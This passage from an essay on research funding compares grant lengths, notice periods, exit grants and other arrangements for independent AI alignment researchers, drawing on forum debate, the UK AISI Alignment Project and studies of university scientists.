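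Short grants also deter some good applicants, as Montgomery argued. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* calls for at least two years of project funding. This recommendation grew out of interviews with senior people in AI assurance (checking that AI systems are safe and reliable), where the need came up repeatedly as a condition for attracting experienced people. Funders will rarely notice this effect, because people who need more security may never apply.

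### Freedom to change projects

Aaron Scher thought Carey was probably right overall, but suggested that a long grant might keep people in work they ought to leave. Someone who has to apply every year anyway can propose a new project with little extra effort, while someone with two years of money left has a reason to carry on. Scher expected people to change direction more often on one-year grants than on three-year grants, and thought this could plausibly do some good.

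Scher had doubts about the argument too. It probably matters most for people early in their careers, who move around more, and much less for those who have spent years on a project. Some researchers may also change direction too easily, following whatever currently excites a prominent figure. Scher had noticed that having a grant made switching harder, and thought this might have helped on balance, since the urge to switch was often too strong.

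A funder can deal with much of this through the terms of the grant. Scher suggested funding people for three years while making it clear that they could change projects. Evan Hubinger, an LTFF manager, had already shown interest in something similar. In *You can talk to EA Funds before applying* (2021), he listed kinds of applications that often excited him but that he rarely saw, including those from people who had a project in mind but didn't want to commit to it "for the duration of a long grant".

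## Longer grants and other proposed arrangements

Some proposals for making independent research more secure change the length of grants, while others change the chance of renewal or how much notice researchers get before funding ends. The proposals also differ in who bears the loss when a project goes badly or a donor pulls out. Under an ordinary one-year grant, the researcher bears most of that risk after the year ends.

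| Proposal | What it changes | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grant of two to five years | Length | The funder, who keeps paying if the work disappoints |
| Long grant that either side can end with notice | Notice, and renewal probability if the funder rarely ends grants | The researcher, beyond the notice period |
| Monthly grant that continues by default | Renewal probability | The researcher, beyond the current month |
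| Smaller automatic payment in the following year | Notice | The funder, up to the size of the payment |
| Exit grant after a refusal | Notice | The funder, for as long as the exit grant lasts |
| Bridge loan | None of the three; it covers late payments | The lender, or the researcher if the grant falls through |
| Faster decisions | Notice | The researcher |
| Early estimate of the chance of renewal | Notice, in part | The researcher |
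| Steady relationship with one grantmaker | Notice, and perhaps renewal probability | The researcher, who depends on one person |

### Two to five years for people with a record

Carey's proposal costs a funder little if the funder would almost always have renewed anyway. Suppose a fund commits to three years at $100,000 a year, and that r is the chance it would have renewed at each yearly review. The average number of years it pays for but would have preferred to cancel is:

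(1 − r) + (1 − r²).

If a researcher has an 80% chance of renewal each year, a three-year grant commits a fund to an expected 0.56 more years of funding than one-year grants would, or 19% of the money. At a 95% chance, the difference is about 0.15 years, or 5%. The first researcher gains more from the three-year grant, which raises the chance of being paid through year three from 64% to 100%, compared with 90% to 100% for the second. Committing to a long grant therefore costs a fund least when the researcher was already fairly safe, though the researcher may not have known it.

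The fund also skips two reviews out of three, and the researcher skips two applications. That saving may be smaller than it looks, because grant writing may have scientific value of its own. Myers (2022), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, found a pattern consistent with this in survey data on how scientists spend their time. John Wentworth needed only about a day per application, so he had little time to save.

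Carey would keep one-year grants for newcomers, but some newcomers may need longer. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd of MATS discussed researchers he calls Connectors, who link abstract theory to experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. Connectors often take years to develop, and few employers are looking for them. Kidd thought the ideal programme for them would last 12 to 24 months. At the time, MATS offered 10 weeks with an optional four-month extension. With longer extensions, it can now support someone for 9 to 15 months in total.

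At least one effective altruism programme has tried two-year renewals. Community Building Grants, which supports people who build local communities, offered them until uncertain funding ended the policy. This suggests that a funder needs predictable funding before it offers two-year renewals. It gives little evidence on whether the renewals helped, since James Herbert's comment about the policy doesn't cover how the recipients fared.

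### Grants that continue until someone ends them

S.E. Montgomery suggested in Carey's thread that funders could give longer grants that either side could end with an agreed period of notice, as in many jobs. This suits a fund that raises money a year at a time. Such a fund would need $9 million to guarantee 30 researchers $100,000 a year for three years. It would need to keep only $750,000 in reserve if the grants had a three-month notice clause.

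The researcher's guarantee shrinks by the same amount. On the first day, someone with an ordinary one-year grant has 12 months of guaranteed income, while someone with the notice clause has three. But the one-year grantee's guaranteed income falls to zero unless the grant is renewed, while the researcher with the clause always has three months ahead. Whether the arrangement feels like a job depends on how often the funder uses the clause.

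Austin Chen, who opposed long commitments, preferred grants that renew each month by default. The funder and researcher would roughly agree on what the work should produce, and the researcher would send updates instead of filling in a full application. He cited a saying from software development, "if it hurts, do it more often." The default matters because even a small monthly chance of losing a grant adds up over a year. For a grant to have an 80% chance of lasting a year, the funder would have to renew 98.2% of grants each month. If it stopped 5% each month, only 54% would last the year.

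Elizabeth, another participant, could imagine being really happy under Chen's system, but only with good grantmakers, who were already in short supply. The LTFF spends roughly four staff hours on each application, which comes to 20 minutes a month over a year. That is enough time for a grantmaker to read a short monthly update, but not to discuss the work every month.

### Money and information near the end of a grant

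Exit grants give researchers time to find something else while leaving the funder free to stop supporting them. They are also fairly cheap. If a fund pays 30 researchers $100,000 a year and doesn't renew six of their grants, three months of exit pay for all six researchers costs $150,000, or 5% of the fund's yearly spending. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder of biomedical research, gives scientists two more years of funding when it ends their appointments (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009, *Incentives and Creativity*).

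One commenter in Carey's thread proposed building the exit money into the original grant. An organisation that received $1 million for one year would automatically get $200,000 for the next, so it could always afford to slow down in an orderly way. For a researcher on $100,000, the same proportion would be $20,000, or about ten weeks' pay. The fund would have to reserve that money for every grantee, but researchers could count on it from the first day, whereas an exit grant usually depends on whether the funder chooses to give one when the original grant ends.

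Bridge loans can support researchers whose grant money is late. Elizabeth suggested that a charity could run them, or that a lender could charge grantmakers a fee. A loan against an approved grant carries little risk, but a researcher who borrows while a renewal is undecided could end up unemployed and in debt if it is refused. Oliver Habryka, who was running Lightspeed Grants, already offered advances to some recipients of its venture grants and hoped to send money within a day or two once the legal arrangements were in place.

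Faster decisions would make such loans less necessary, but reviewers are only one cause of delay. Habryka's own round was late mainly because the funders hadn't decided how much to give. He had allowed a week for that and came to expect about three. Linch doubted that the LTFF could promise an answer by a fixed date, but even a target helps applicants plan. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, which is open to individuals, has quarterly deadlines and aims for decisions within eight weeks. Someone whose money runs out on 31 December can apply by 30 September and expect a decision about five weeks before then. Applying by 30 June would give four months' notice, but the applicant would have three months less work to show.

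A funder can also tell applicants their chances before it decides. Habryka was happy to give applicants a probability, which for some was above 95%. An estimate doesn't change the risk, but it helps people plan, for example by signing a lease if their chances are 95% or looking for work if they are 40%. The researcher porby, who had applied too late, wanted something like this but worried that it would take grantmakers too much time. Estimates can also go out of date. An encouraging one from the LTFF in mid-2022 might have been badly wrong by the end of the year, when the fund raised its standard.

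A steady relationship with one grantmaker would naturally provide much of this information, and another participant in Carey's thread preferred that to grants of three years or more. But it would take a lot of the grantmaker's time. Talking to each of 30 researchers for an hour a month would take 360 hours a year, about a fifth of a full-time job. That is 12 hours per researcher, three times the four hours the LTFF spent on each application. The researcher also depends on that grantmaker staying in the job. When the LTFF closed in 2026, an informal understanding with one of its managers would have been hard to transfer to a successor.

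### A basic income for researchers

rime took the argument for long grants further and suggested that funders consider paying motivated altruists a basic income for several years. Recipients could then work on whatever they thought most valuable, without having to choose something a funder could easily check. The case rests partly on rime's estimate that only 1% of projects would be in the top tenth for both value and ease of explanation.

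That figure assumes that a project's value and how easy it is to explain are independent, and it changes a lot if they are related. If both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, about 32% of the most valuable tenth of projects are also in the easiest tenth to explain, so 3.2% of all projects are in both groups. With a correlation of −0.5, the figure drops below 0.1%.

Nobody can yet measure how valuable most alignment projects were, so it is hard to say whether projects that are easier to explain tend to be more valuable or less. A researcher who understands a problem well can often explain it well, which would make the correlation positive. rime gave a reason to expect the opposite, which is that projects that are easy to explain are more likely to attract commercial money already, leaving the neglected ones harder to describe. Azoulay and colleagues recount a famous case that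 fits rime's worry. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Reviewers approved of two and advised him to drop the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it, had strong results within four years, and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. A yearly review might well have come before he had any results to report, but reviewers may also have been right to discourage many other researchers for each one like him.

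The calculation also assumes a very strict funder. If a fund required projects to be among the 37% easiest to explain, in line with the LTFF's old acceptance rate, and ease of explanation were independent of value, it would lose 63% of the most valuable projects instead of 90%, which is still a serious loss.

A funder that offers a basic income must still choose whom to pay. rime argued that people can't reliably rank experts who are much more competent than they are. If so, a funder will struggle to pick the right recipients as well as the right projects, and will be committed to its mistakes for years. Looking at applicants' past work helps, but it makes the arrangement similar to Carey's long grants, with fewer conditions on how the money is used.

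### Jobs in new organisations

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn (2023) wanted more organisations that could offer full-time jobs. Hobbhahn had just started one, Apollo Research, and admitted to being biased. He thought its first hiring round had attracted enough good candidates to staff a handful of new organisations. He guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places, depending on how much training employers were willing to give.

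Hobbhahn called independent research a "band-aid" and a temporary solution for a small group, arguing that almost nobody with a family or existing work experience would take the risk and that many people do better work in a team. Hobbhahn also had the impression, based on anecdotal evidence, that women were less willing than men to work independently. The claim about families is too sweeping, but it agrees with Montgomery's account of who doesn't apply.

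Hobbhahn proposed helping new groups start by giving up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each to do research for about a year. Even if more than half of the new organisations failed, the loss would be small, because many of their staff would otherwise have contributed nothing to AI safety. They would also have learned useful skills and could look for work at the surviving organisations.

A job at such a group, though, would begin with about as much guaranteed money as a one-year grant. A group does spread some risks, because a person whose project fails can join a colleague's, and one member can raise money for everyone. But if the funder declines to renew, everyone loses their income at once. The security Hobbhahn had in mind comes later, when an organisation has several funders or a long commitment from one. Chen thought focused research organisations, teams set up to reach a particular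 scientific goal, were perhaps the closest thing to stable multi-year grants, but counted only about three.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, leads a recent scheme that offered alignment researchers more than a year of funding. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AISI, 2025) recommended projects of 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if UK AISI paid for them directly. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

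The scheme formally required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with a host organisation for the length of the grant. But in answers to questions from a webinar, the organisers welcomed independent researchers and said they would usually pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the money. The scheme normally paid monthly in arrears, once recipients had reported on agreed milestones. If a project could not be finished, funders could stop paying or ask for part of the money back. A two-year award on these terms gives less security than two years' pay in advance.

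This funding was also hard to win. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications led to 101 shortlisted proposals and 60 awards. The three projects it highlighted belonged to a nonprofit and to professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* uses "independent" for research outside the leading AI companies, which includes work by university employees.

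When UK AISI announced the awards, it planned to open another round in the summer. Applications are now closed, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to run more academic grant programmes. A recipient with two years of funding therefore has little idea whether more will follow.

The Transformative AI Fund could also pay an individual for more than a year, since the top of its typical grant range would cover 18 months at $100,000 a year.

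### Evidence from university scientists

Azoulay and colleagues examined what happens when a funder tolerates early failure. They compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who still had to get most of their research money from other sources, especially the NIH. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI scientists in past publications, funding and other respects.

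HHMI support increased the number of papers a scientist published by an estimated 39%, and the number in the most cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment, and they changed topics more, which suggests that they were taking bigger risks.

Grant length can explain only part of this. HHMI typically appointed people for five years, while the main NIH grant ran for three to five. HHMI also provided generous budgets, prestige and detailed feedback, and let scientists drop one project for another. Its first renewal review was lenient, so early renewal was likely. The second was much stricter, but two years of exit funding gave people plenty of notice. HHMI also chose its scientists for their promise, and weighting can't fully correct for qualities the data don't record.

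The theory behind the study conflicts with Chen's wish to choose the best people again each year. In Manso's model, a funder best encourages exploration by committing not to drop someone after poor early results, even when dropping them would make sense at the time. Researchers who know the funder will reconsider them every year have reason to choose work that will look good by the next review.

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to isolate the effect of grant length. They emailed about 132,000 professors at about 150 American institutions and analysed 4,175 responses, 59% of them from tenured professors. Each professor imagined receiving a grant with a random value between $100,000 and $2 million and a random length between two and ten years, then picked the two most important changes it would allow in their research.

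Doubling a grant's length reduced the share of professors who chose working faster by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 36%. It had no clear effect on risk-taking overall, but the effect was about 7 points larger for tenured professors than for others. Myers and Tham concluded that long grants encourage risk mainly among people who already have job security. Changes of a realistic size, 15 to 30%, shifted any of these choices by only one or two points.

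In a second exercise, the professors saw a short grant and said how large a longer one would have to be to appeal to them equally. They would give up about $57,000 for an extra year, or 7% of an average grant of $782,000. Excluding the tenth of respondents who gave up the largest share, the figure was about $34,000.

Alignment researchers may care more about grant length than these professors did. The professors were choosing how long they had to spend a fixed sum, while Carey wanted funders to promise more years of pay. The professors also had employers, and on average only about 16% of their salary came from grants, whereas a personal grant may be an independent researcher's entire income. Myers and Tham found that professors who disliked risk, or who had trouble raising money elsewhere, were willing to give up more money for a longer grant.
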